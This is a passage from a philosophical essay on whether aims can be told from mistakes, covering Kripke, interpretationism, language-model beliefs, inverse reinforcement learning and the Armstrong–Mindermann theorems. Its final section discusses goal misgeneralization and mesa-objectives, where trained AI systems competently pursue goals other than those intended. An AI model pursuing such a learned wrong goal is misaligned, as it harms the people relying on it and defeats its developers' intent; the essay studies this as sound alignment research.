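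The two interpretations differ in how well they account for the rest of the game. The player had twice moved her queen out of danger, thought for ten minutes before the losing move, and fought on for another twenty moves afterwards. All of this makes sense if she wanted to win and lost the queen by mistake, but it is hard to see why she saved the queen twice if she wanted to lose it. We could add that she wanted to keep it until the twenty-fourth move, lose it to a knight and then win anyway. This fits everything she did and involves no mistake, but it leaves her changes of mind unexplained and gives us no basis for predicting her next game. If she was trying to win throughout, we can expect her to try to win that game too, and to miss a fork now and then.

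In a different setting, the same move might call for the other interpretation. If a father loses his queen early in every game against his six-year-old daughter, but never at his club, he is probably letting her win.

This method avoids a problem that dispositionalists had with self-correction. The player would take her move back if someone pointed out the knight, and Blackburn would use that disposition to set the standard for the move. An interpretationist can treat it as one disposition among many. The man who insisted that 19 + 19 is 28 was baffled when his guests had no chairs. An interpreter can ask which aim makes the most sense of both his stubbornness and his bafflement, and conclude that he is trying to add but does it badly and won't admit it.

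It follows that a system can make mistakes only if it does enough other things for the mistakes to stand out. A child who forgets to carry also counts sweets and shares them out, which gives us reason to think she is trying to add. If a machine does nothing but add without carrying, and we consider only its behaviour, the best interpretation is either that it never makes a mistake or that it has no aims.

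### Is rationality a norm or a model?

All of these interpreters assume that the people they interpret are largely rational. Davidson thought that an ideal of rationality is part of what it is to have a mind, so he didn't regard this assumption as a generalization that might have turned out false. On his view, if we could find no reasonably coherent pattern in a creature's behaviour, we would have no grounds for saying that it believed or wanted anything.

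Colin McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objected that Davidson had made true belief too easy to guarantee. He argued that if interpretation had to be charitable, traditional doubts about whether we know anything of the external world could never arise, which he considered absurd. Davidson gladly accepted that his view answers the sceptic. But an interpretationist can avoid the dispute by following Lewis and requiring that beliefs be reasonable, given the person's evidence, rather than true. The shopper's belief that the yellow tub contains butter is false but reasonable, given the tub's colour.

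Others treat rationality as only a predictive model. Economists often assume that firms maximize profits, and they can drop the assumption when it predicts badly, without accusing anyone of failing to do what they ought. Lederman and Mahowald, whose tests fit this approach, point out that beliefs and desires can still explain most of what people do, even though we need biology to explain shivering and slips of the tongue.

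The predictive approach has trouble when two interpretations predict equally well. Suppose the chess player regularly misses knight forks. We could say that she always wants to win and overlooks them, or that she wants to win except when a knight is about to fork her queen, and then wants to lose the queen and appear upset. We can keep adding desires to the second interpretation until it makes the same predictions as the first about everything she would ever do. The first is still easier to use, but it would be odd if what she wanted depended on which calculations other people find easy.

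Appealing to rationality doesn't help if being rational only means having beliefs, desires and actions that fit together. A player who wants to lose her queen, sees how to do it and does it is coherent. This interpretation might even make her seem more rational than one on which she blundered, because it attributes no mistake to her. To rule it out, we have to say that a sudden, pointless wish to lose her queen is less reasonable to attribute to her than a lapse of attention.

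### What it is reasonable to want

Robert Williams develops this idea in the most detail in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021). He first uses biological functions, much as Neander did, to explain what perceptions and bodily movements represent. He then adds facts about which beliefs the evidence justifies and which actions an agent's beliefs and desires justify. On his view, the correct interpretation of the inner states that link perception to movement is the one that makes the agent most rational. Rationality here includes both responding to good reasons (*substantive* rationality) and having attitudes that fit together (*structural* rationality).

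Pautz's review of Williams's book, *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, illustrates the theory with Sally, who dodges a rock thrown at her. The obvious interpretation is that she believes the rock is coming towards her and doesn't want it to hit her. On a perverse alternative, she believes the rock is flying away, wants it to hit her, and thinks that moving aside will magically make it turn round. Dodging makes sense on either interpretation. But Sally can see the rock coming and has good reason to want to avoid pain, so the perverse interpretation makes her grossly unreasonable without making better sense of the dodge. Pautz notes that the correct interpretation only has to minimize irrationality, so Sally can still have some silly beliefs and desires.

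Such a charitable interpreter can still attribute terrible aims. Suppose a man puts arsenic in his partner's tea. He ought not to want his partner dead, so we could make him look better by supposing that he thinks the arsenic is sugar. But that would not explain why he hides the packet and refuses the tea himself. We make more sense of him overall if we give him sensible beliefs and the aim of killing his partner.

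Kripke's "should" was supposed to follow from what a person intends, whereas in Williams's theory facts about what people ought to believe and do help to determine what they intend. The resulting aim can be one that nobody ought to have or act on, so the theory is compatible with the claim that an intention by itself gives no one a reason to carry it out.

The theory falls short for anyone who hopes to explain aims in purely descriptive terms, because it relies on normative facts and, as Pautz points out, Williams offers no naturalistic account of them. It is also unclear how to weigh one kind of unreasonableness against another, such as a slightly careless belief against a slightly odd desire. Siantonas (2023) proposes a different standard, on which the correct interpretation is the one that makes the agent best disposed to know things.

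### Why adding is a better thing to intend

Lewis's claim that addition is a more natural function than quaddition is part of this account of interpretation, though philosophers often present it separately. In what Williams calls the folklore version of Lewis's view (*Normative Reference Magnets*), an interpretation is better for making people's firmest beliefs true and for taking their words to stand for natural properties. Natural properties are then *reference magnets*, meaning that words tend to refer to them whether or not anyone has a reason to talk about those properties.

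Williams objects that magnets can give words the wrong meanings. In one example, a community of egoists blame one another for acts they call "wrong", and believe that an act is wrong if it fails to serve the interests of the person who does it. Serving one's own interests may be a basic notion in economics or psychology, and so as natural as any moral property. The folklore version would then imply that their word "wrong" is about self-interest, and that everything they say about it is true. Williams thinks they are talking about moral wrongness and have a mistaken theory of it.

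He prefers a version on which naturalness matters because it affects what is reasonable. According to many theories of evidence, someone who has examined 500 emeralds and found them all green has reason to believe that all emeralds are green, but no reason to believe that they are all grue. We should therefore interpret her as believing that they are all green. Lewis made a similar point about desires in 1983. He said we should presume that a person wants a long life, rather than a long life unless she was born on a Monday, and in that case a life lasting an even number of weeks.

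This also gives us a reason to interpret Jones as adding. Someone setting out chairs for groups of 68 and 57 guests has good reason to want the answer 125 and no reason to want 5. A spy enciphering a message has good reason to leave out the carrying. The reason-based version can therefore attribute different aims to the spy and to the child who forgets to carry. This was difficult if naturalness alone decided the interpretation, because addition is the more natural function in both cases.

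Skaddition is harder to exclude, because no one will ever need chairs for that many guests. Lewis noticed that the same problem arises for whole minds. Williams explains that for any sensible interpretation of a person, we can construct another that gives her the same opinions and preferences about everything in a bubble of space and time around her, but none about anything outside it. Both interpretations make equally good sense of what she does.

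Williams answers that substantive rationality favours the interpretation without the bubble. It would be strange for someone to care about pain except when it will happen on a future Tuesday, even if her preferences were consistent. Aiming to add only up to some enormous number, for no reason, seems strange in the same way. This is probably an interpretationist's best explanation of why Jones isn't skadding, but it depends on a disputed claim about reasons. Williams acknowledges that *subjective Bayesians*, who hold that any consistent set of initial probabilities is as rational as any other, would deny that people who expect emeralds to be grue are unreasonable. They could say the same about people who skadd.

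### When two interpretations are equally good

Two interpretations that fit a system equally well sometimes differ only in how they describe the same facts. Davidson compared this to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. In such cases, there is nothing further to discover about which interpretation is right.

Other ties between interpretations matter more. The woman who trusts her marbles on some days and her written method on others might mean addition and make mistakes on paper, or she might mean addition without carrying and make mistakes with marbles. If both interpretations attribute the same number of equally understandable mistakes to her, they may be equally good. But 28 is a wrong answer to 19 + 19 only on the first interpretation, so they aren't two ways of recording the same facts.

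Dennett accepted that such cases are possible. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argued that two interpreters might find different patterns in one person's behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that no deeper fact would show which was right. We can still treat as settled whatever the best interpretations agree on. The woman's answer of 12 to 5 + 7 is correct on both interpretations, and only sums that involve carrying lack a standard of correctness.

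Lewis's interpreter could also look for a difference inside her, and there is an independent reason to allow this. Pautz describes *Blockhead*, a robot imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which behaves exactly as a person would by looking up every response in a huge table. If only behaviour mattered, Blockhead would have that person's beliefs and desires, but most people find it hard to believe that it has any. Williams excludes Blockhead by requiring a believer to have separate inner states that play the roles of particular beliefs. Pautz replies that this may exclude too much, because a conscious creature might run on a neural network whose activity doesn't divide neatly into such states, and it seems that she could still have beliefs.

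### Do language models want anything?

Lederman and Mahowald think that interpretationists have a good case for attributing beliefs and desires to language models. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it might add that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. The numerical weights in the network fully explain this output, but nobody can use them to predict what the model will write next. It is much easier to predict this by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor, and the predictions are mostly right. Lederman and Mahowald stress that a model can have beliefs and desires without being conscious or especially intelligent, and note that on many views fish have beliefs and desires too.

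They also argue from new names. On a standard theory, people introduce a name by intending to use it for a particular individual. In one of their examples, a language model uses an invented name, "Marion Starlight", for Robespierre. If the model has no intentions, either the name is meaningless or we need a new theory of how names are introduced. In *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye accept that models' words are meaningless, arguing that language models can't plausibly have the kinds of intentions that meaning requires.

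Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious than Lederman and Mahowald. They think the most serious objection is instability. A slight change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal by whatever means are available. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, one trying to win at chess and another to write a poem. Or the model may always have the same underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and not always say what it believes.

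The second reply is less convincing as it stands. If we could describe any answer as an attempt to please the user, that goal would be no better than the apple's desire to fall. We would need to be able to use it to predict which answers the system will give. The first reply fits Chalmers's proposal in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of particular conversations, not to the underlying model.

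Systems that act over many steps provide better evidence. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a simulated town, Smallville, whose inhabitants are programs built around a language model, with text files recording their memories and plans. One inhabitant had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what they would like to do and used their suggestions. Unless we attribute that goal to it, it is hard to see what its many conversations had in common. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point about coding agents, which divide a task into parts, test their work and try something else when a plan fails.

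Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for doubt. A coding agent gets its goal from a user's instructions, has no memory of earlier sessions, and responds to a mixture of influences from training and instructions that may not form a coherent set of desires. The first reason seems unimportant, since Anscombe's shopper is trying to buy butter even if his wife wrote the list. The second is also weak, because someone can want to win today's game without remembering last week's. The possible lack of coherence is more serious, because interpretationists attribute aims on the basis of coherence. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the question is still open.

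Williams also says that to interpret an alien mind, we would need an account of what is rational for aliens, which we don't have. Sally's reasons to avoid pain helped us rule out the perverse interpretation of why she dodged the rock. It is much less clear what a language model has reason to want, so charity helps us less in choosing between interpretations of it.

Chalmers has proposed a way to discuss these systems without settling whether they have minds. As Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers defines *quasi-beliefs* and *quasi-desires* exactly as interpretationists define beliefs and desires, but offers this only as a definition of new terms. Congdon's example is that Anthropic's model Claude seems to quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists. These terms avoid arguments about whether the desire is real, but they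 leave open which desire it is, because interpretations that assign different quasi-desires can be equally good.

Looking inside the models might break some of these ties. Chalmers wants researchers to build *thought logs*, which would list a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. In his example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning and a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win. Researchers have already made some progress with beliefs. Chalmers describes a network trained on the board game Othello, in which they found patterns of activity corresponding to the colour of each square. When they changed a black piece's pattern to a white piece's, the network made moves that suited a white piece. If a chess network lost its queen to a fork while its inner record of the board had the knight on the wrong square, that would be strong evidence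 that it had overlooked the fork.

Goals are harder to log. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes identifying them by listing the typical features and functions of beliefs, desires and intentions and checking which list an inner state matches. But a state counts as a desire to win largely because it leads the system to make moves that would win if its beliefs were true. To label the state, researchers would therefore have to decide which of the system's moves were failed attempts to win. Chalmers himself says that theories that identify a state's content by its effects often leave many indeterminacies.

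## Can an objective be inferred from the behaviour of an agent that makes mistakes?

AI researchers have tried to program something like the philosophers' ideal interpreter. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, they try to infer an agent's *reward function*, which scores states and actions, from the agent's behaviour. This reverses the training of DQN, in which engineers supplied the reward and the network learned how to act. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

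Inferring an objective from behaviour is useful for tasks where nobody knows how to write down a suitable reward, such as scrambling an egg. It is also useful for prediction, and economists use very similar methods for this. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that there is little record of how Danes behave when the tax is lower. Economists used car buyers' choices under the high tax to estimate what the buyers want, then calculated what they would do under other taxes. The economists inferred people's aims from some of their dispositions and used those aims to predict their other dispositions.

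### What a flawless agent leaves open

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed agent acted optimally. Even under this assumption, many reward functions fit any given behaviour. If every action earns zero reward, no action is better than another, so any behaviour is optimal. Doubling all the rewards also doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, but this ambiguity is harmless because the agent's preferences stay in the same order.

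A more troublesome ambiguity is *potential shaping*. Take any reward function r, attach a number h(s) to each state, and define:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, the sum is over all possible next states, and β discounts later rewards. The agent gets a bonus for heading towards a state with a high h and loses it again on leaving, so no plan gains an advantage over another and the same behaviour is optimal for r and r′.

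Suppose a woman walks over a bridge to her office each morning. If we ignore discounting, two reward functions explain her walk equally well. The first gives her 10 points for arriving and nothing for the journey. The second gives her 4 points for setting out towards the bridge and 6 for going on from there to the office, and takes away 4 if she turns back. Then the bridge closes, and a guard sends home anyone who sets out for it. Under the first reward function she now has no reason to leave the house, but under the second she has a reason to set out again and again.

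We could therefore tell which reward function she has from what she does when the bridge is closed. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that observing an agent in two environments can identify its rewards up to a constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different effects in each. With only one environment, according to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the remaining ambiguity in one standard model consists of potential shaping and changes to the rewards for events that never happen. Researchers don't always need to remove this ambiguity, because some predictions are the same for every reward function that fits the observed behaviour.

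Inferring an objective is harder when other agents are involved. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that the exact reward sometimes cannot be recovered from a fixed pair of players' policies, and instead seeks a reward that leads to roughly the same strategic behaviour.

An agent's choices also depend on its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how often each one works. We know it is trying to get the best average outcome. Now it has to treat patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure. They construct two models of the disease that both fit everything observed so far. In one, the first treatment would work for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The AI's past choices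 don't show which model it has, so we can't tell which treatment it would choose, even though we know its objective and assume it makes no mistakes.

Still, these results are encouraging for the view that dispositions fix aims. If an agent always acts optimally and we know its beliefs, enough facts about what it would do in different environments leave very little doubt about its aim, but people don't always act optimally.

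### Two unknowns

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer about an agent when we don't know how rational it is. They use three definitions:

- A *policy* π gives the action that the agent takes in each state.
- A reward function R assigns a number from −1 to 1 to each action in each state.
- A *planner* p is a function from reward functions to policies. It represents how well or badly the agent pursues its objective, including all its biases.

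An agent is then a pair (p, R), which is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem has a one-line proof.

**Theorem 1.** For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

*Proof.* Let p be the planner that gives π whatever reward function we put into it. Then p(R) = π.

The second half of the theorem is that any planner capable of producing π produces it from some reward function, which is true by the definition of "capable". So an agent's behaviour rules out no reward function, and it rules out only planners that could never produce it.

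### Five accounts of one shopper

Suppose a shopper chooses between butter and margarine in only two states, one where the tubs look different and one where they look alike. His policy is to take butter in the first state and margarine in the second. The table gives five pairs compatible with this policy, with the reward for butter listed before the reward for margarine.

| Pair | Rewards when tubs differ | Rewards when tubs look alike | Planner |
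|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Follows the policy whatever the rewards are |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the item with the higher reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Takes the item with the lower reward |
| Butter-seeker | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Takes the higher when tubs differ, the lower when they look alike |
| Margarine-seeker | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Takes the lower when tubs differ, the higher when they look alike |

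Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the top three *degenerate*, and we can construct them for any policy. The indifferent shopper wants nothing and acts by reflex. The greedy shopper wants to do exactly what he does, so he never makes a mistake. This interpretation is the simple theory that a system aims at whatever it tends to do. The anti-greedy shopper wants to do the opposite of whatever he does, so he fails every time.

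The butter-seeker is the man we have assumed so far, who wants butter but takes margarine by mistake when the two tubs look alike. We get the margarine-seeker by reversing both the butter-seeker's rewards and his planner. He wants margarine and gets it when the tubs look alike, but somehow takes butter by mistake when they look different.

Watching the shopper for longer wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows his whole policy and so has no more behaviour to learn about in this environment. Adding a state in which someone shows him the label wouldn't help either, because we can extend each of the five pairs to fit what he does there. For example, the greedy shopper now also wants to put margarine back after reading the label.

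Observing him in other environments would not necessarily help either. We could treat several environments as regions of one larger environment, and Theorem 1 would apply to that too. Observing the woman in different environments helped because we assumed that she would act optimally whether or not the bridge was open.

The ambiguity matters if a machine has to act on the man's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result about *regret*, the reward an agent loses by not acting optimally. Whatever the machine does, the man's behaviour is consistent with some reward function for which the machine's regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

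### Why simplicity does not help

When many hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that this doesn't work here. They measure the simplicity of an object by its *Kolmogorov complexity* K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

If we have any compatible pair, we can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. This takes a short extra instruction, of length c₁, so the policy can't be much more complex than the pair:

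K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁

And if we have the policy, we can build the indifferent pair by adding a planner that always gives that policy and a reward of zero. This takes another short instruction, of length c₂:

K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(π) + c₂

Together, these imply that the indifferent pair is at most c₁ + c₂ more complex than the simplest compatible pair. The same reasoning applies to the greedy pair, whose reward function gives 1 to whatever the policy does, and to the anti-greedy pair. All three are therefore nearly as simple as any compatible pair.

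We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a plausible account from its reverse. Turning the butter-seeker into the margarine-seeker requires adding little more than two minus signs, so the two pairs have nearly the same complexity.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any reasonable account of a human being is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify all the person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to quantify each such effect and settle disputed questions, such as which choices are rational in well-known puzzles about risk. The conjecture is plausible, though their support for it is mostly informal. But they don't need it to show that simplicity fails to select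 the reasonable pair, because the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair could be.

If we compare only the reward functions, wanting butter is simpler than wanting butter or margarine depending on how the tubs look, but wanting nothing is simpler still. If we compare only the planners, the greedy one is simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them, such as a shopper who is indifferent in some states and greedy in others.

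A more technical objection is that Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. If a language used the single symbol 0 for the butter-seeker and very long strings for every other pair, the butter-seeker would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to languages in which the basic steps of their argument take only a short program. They have no precise account of which languages are reasonable. But to make the butter-seeker much simpler than the margarine-seeker, a language would have to require a long program just to write a minus sign, and we would choose such a language only if we had already decided which man we were looking at.

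I think a better reply relies on the structure of the shortest program for the man's policy instead of its length. If he really is trying to buy butter, that program might have one part that represents butter as his goal and another that fails to tell the tubs apart. The indifferent pair would then be simple only because its planner contained a system that seeks butter.

### Money or love

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves consider structure in an appendix about a poker game. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards include another king and two tens, so she has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice has to call or fold, and she calls.

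She may want to win Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that he probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win, having judged from his confidence that he has the tens. Both reward functions explain the call, even though they are exact opposites in this situation.

If we could read Alice's program, we might be able to tell them apart. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above half. The other estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half.

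Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this works only if the labels in the program mean what they appear to mean. A variable called "chance of winning" might contain Alice's chance of losing, in which case "call if it is below half" would be the rule of someone who wants money. A brain has no such labels. We would have to work out what each part represents, and we saw that a complete account of a device's mechanism can leave this open. Structure is still valuable evidence. If the part of Alice's program that estimates her chances takes no information from Bob's behaviour, she isn't calling because he looks confident.

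### How this differs from Kripke's argument

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is formal and similar to Kripke's problem of error, though they don't cite him. In their model, the planner accounts for a person's mistakes and the reward function represents what the person intends. We can't work out either without knowing the other.

The finitude problem doesn't arise in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems, because the policy gives an action for every state. Kripke's sceptic also grants much more than a policy, including every thought and feeling the person has had. So if Kripke is right, Alice's thoughts don't determine what she is aiming at any more than her behaviour does, whereas the theorems leave open that her thoughts might. The theorems also take for granted what a reward function is about. They don't address whether a reward for butter might be a reward for butter until 2030 and margarine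 after that.

Most importantly, whether an observer can infer an aim from dispositions is a different question from whether those dispositions make it the agent's aim. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that there is a true planner and a true reward function, and ask whether an observer could find them. A dispositionalist can accept everything they prove, because dispositionalists propose a further rule for getting from dispositions to aims, beyond requiring that some planner could turn the reward function into the person's policy. Blackburn's rule, for instance, gives priority to the answers a person would keep after investigation. Mathematically, a rule can assign a single reward function to each policy. "Always choose the greedy pair" does this, though it is a bad rule.

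An observer can't infer the right rule from the policy. As in Soames's distinction, the shopper's dispositions might make it true that he is after butter without allowing anyone to deduce it. So the theorems don't refute dispositionalism, but they do show how much it depends on the rule that links dispositions to aims.

### Is the missing premise an ought?

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of a problem raised by David Hume, who argued that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. In their version, behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" to infer the reward function from behaviour.

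But a person's reward function isn't a claim about what ought to be. A correct account of the poisoner's objective gives a high score to his partner's death, even though he has no reason to cause it. Engineers who want a machine to help people get what they want are assuming that it should do so, but that is a separate premise, and a doubtful one in the poisoner's case.

The argument has the same logical form as Hume's. Its premises are only about behaviour, its conclusion is about a reward function, and something has to connect them. But many ordinary inferences have this form. A thermometer's readings depend on both the temperature and the thermometer's errors, so any set of readings fits any temperatures if we can assume whatever errors we like. To infer the temperature, we need an assumption about how thermometers err, and we would not call that assumption normative.

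According to Armstrong and Mindermann, normative assumptions encode beliefs about which reward functions are likely and about what counts as approximately rational behaviour. The beliefs about likelihood are descriptive. "People often mix up tubs that look alike" is a claim about how people err, and a doctor who thinks the shopper ought to avoid butter could still rely on it. Beliefs about what counts as rational are harder to classify. They involve facts about what people have reason to want if, as Williams holds, the correct account of someone is the one that makes them most reasonable, but not if rationality is only a model that predicts behaviour. The theorems therefore show that we need some further assumption, but they don't show that aims are normative, because philosophers can still disagree about what kind of fact would make that assumption correct.

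We can check a thermometer by putting it in melting ice, because we know independently that the temperature is 0°C. To check an assumption about how people err, however, we would need some cases where we already knew what they were aiming at.

Armstrong and Mindermann note that people judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. They infer that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. This seems right if "observation" means watching behaviour. But people usually know what they intend without watching what they do, so each of us can compare our own mistakes with our own aims. We may simply assume that others err in similar ways.

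### Assuming a kind of mistake

In practice, researchers restrict the planner. The most common assumption is *noisy rationality*, on which people can choose any action but are more likely to choose better ones:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

Here Q(s, a) is the total expected reward, as it was for DQN, the sum is over all the available actions, and σ says how noisy the choices are. If we know σ, we can work back from how often someone chooses each action to how strongly they prefer it:

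Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = σ log(P(a | s)/P(a′ | s))

Suppose σ is 1. A man who takes butter 73% of the time prefers it to margarine by about 1 unit, and a man who takes it 88% of the time prefers it by about 2. If two shoppers with these preferences never made mistakes, both would take butter every time, and we couldn't tell them apart by their choices. So an agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its objective than one that doesn't, as long as we know what kind of mistakes it makes.

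But the formula also fits choices that aren't mistakes. Rawat and Rust explain that economists use it for people who always choose what is best for them, and whose choices look random because they depend on passing preferences that the person knows about and the economist doesn't. Some AI researchers treat the same randomness as error. When the man takes margarine, as he does 12% of the time, he may have slipped, or he may have felt like margarine that day. For a single choice like this one, both interpretations give the same probabilities.

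Noisy rationality also gives the wrong result for systematic errors. Our shopper takes margarine every time the tubs look alike, so the formula implies that he strongly prefers margarine in that state. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes a general result by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate that the assumption of noisy rationality reliably identifies what would be optimal for an agent only if the agent takes its best action more often than any other.

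Other researchers have modelled particular biases, such as impatience, sensitivity to risk and false beliefs about what one's actions will do. But nobody expects to list every human bias, so the model will always be partly wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly how far an agent can depart from the standard models before those models lead to faulty conclusions about its reward function. Earlier results are mixed. In experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, the wrong model led to large errors about the reward, but a better model reduced them. Joey Hong and colleagues proved that when actions can vary continuously, arbitrarily small errors in the model can lead to almost arbitrarily large errors about the reward.

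One alternative is to specify only the size of an agent's mistakes, not their kind. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) considers several imperfect agents that share an objective, each with a stated limit on how far it falls short of the best possible result. The method keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits. Adding agents can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged, and under some conditions the set shrinks to the reward functions that fit a perfect agent, even if no perfect agent is ever observed.

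We can apply a simplified version of the method to the shopper. Suppose he gets 1 point for each purchase he wants, and the tubs look alike on a tenth of his trips. He then loses an average of 0.1 points per trip if he wants butter and 0.9 if he wants margarine. If we know that he loses at most 0.2 on average, we can rule out margarine, but not the greedy account, on which he loses nothing. But suppose his sister wants the same thing, always takes butter, and loses at most 0.05 on average. On the greedy account, she would lose 0.1 by taking butter when the tubs look alike, so we can rule that out too.

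This inference depends entirely on the limits and the shared objective, and neither comes from the behaviour. If the tubs looked alike on half his trips, he would lose 0.5 whether he wanted butter or margarine, so no limit on his own losses could show which he wanted. Kim and colleagues also note that a reward function that gives every action the same score always remains a candidate, and they need extra measures to exclude it.

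### Learning the mistakes from data

We could also try to learn how people err instead of assuming it. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a network to act as a planner, using examples of behaviour paired with the reward functions behind them. They could then search for the reward function that best explained new behaviour. They also tried a version that didn't need known rewards but assumed that people are close to noisily rational. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues found significant practical difficulties with learning a planner from data.

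Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. They prove that with enough data it does as well as any method could with the same evidence. The method scored close to the maximum on a test that Shah and colleagues devised for inferring rewards from flawed behaviour. It also worked on simulated robot tasks in which the demonstrations were far from optimal. Researchers don't need to specify what kind of mistakes people make, but the people the network is later used on have to behave in the same way as those it was trained on.

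Two papers deal with mistakes that vary. Earlier attempts to learn how people fall short assumed that a person's policy stays the same, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone who is still improving. This could help with the child who answers 32 to 27 + 15. If her answer changes to 42 as she practises, and we assume that practice brings people closer to what they are aiming at, she was probably trying to add all along. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) concerns people who rate language models' answers. It criticizes methods that treat all ratings as less reliable in a situation prone to bias, because some raters avoid the bias and their ratings are still good evidence.

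None of this contradicts Theorem 1. Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that methods that use only behaviour have to make strong assumptions about how rewards lead to it. Their method avoids these assumptions by using known rewards, which serve the same purpose as the melting ice, but this leaves the question of how anyone could know the rewards.

The obvious way to identify mistakes is to tell people what to do. If an experimenter asks a hundred people to fetch butter and some return with margarine, it is reasonable to count the margarine as a mistake. The request gives researchers a standard that doesn't depend on what people then do. But researchers have to assume that people understood the request and were trying to carry it out. They also have to assume that people make the same mistakes when they follow instructions as when they pursue their own aims. Someone who is careful in an experiment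 may be less careful when shopping for themselves, and researchers then have no request to compare the purchases with.

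## How do AI researchers tell a wrong aim from a failed attempt?

Engineers who train an AI system know what they want it to do. If it does something else, it may have tried and failed, or it may have had a different aim all along. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an incompetent agent only causes accidents, while an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad results. Making a system more capable should reduce the danger from incompetence, but it could increase the danger from a wrong goal.

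### What a system appears to be optimizing

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, named several things that a trained system's "objective" might mean. The *base objective* is whatever the training process rewards. After training, a network may also contain its own search process, which compares possible plans and picks those that score highest on an internal criterion. They call this criterion the *mesa-objective*. The *behavioural objective* is what the system appears to be optimizing, defined as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the system's behaviour.

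This definition depends on what "perfect" means. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that unlimited data isn't enough and that the observer also has to know how well the system pursues its objective. If the observer assumes the system never makes mistakes, everything it does becomes part of its objective. Hubinger and colleagues accept this result for things that don't optimize anything. A bottle cap's behavioural objective is to behave like a bottle cap, which they think is neither interesting nor useful to know.

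They expect the behavioural objective to be more informative when a system does contain a search process, since the mesa-objective then guides what it does. But suppose a shopping robot searches for plans that would get it butter, and its camera can't tell similar tubs apart. Its mesa-objective is butter, but if we assume that it makes no mistakes, its behavioural objective is the same as the greedy shopper's. The two objectives differ exactly where the robot makes a performance error, so we would need to know the mesa-objective to recognize the error. To find it, we would have to work out which part of the robot's internals represents a goal, which was already difficult with Alice's poker program. Many networks may not contain a search process.

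Leike and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea of perfect inference in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* to describe a gap between the reward that engineers give an agent and the reward it seems to be optimizing. Several of the causes they list are ordinary failures of learning, such as rewards that are too rare, too little exploration, or training that stalls early. So an agent that shows this gap may have learned the wrong aim, or it may not have learned how to achieve the right one.

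### The coin at the end of the level

Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it might head for the doors or the red objects. Langosco and colleagues ran experiments like this with real agents.

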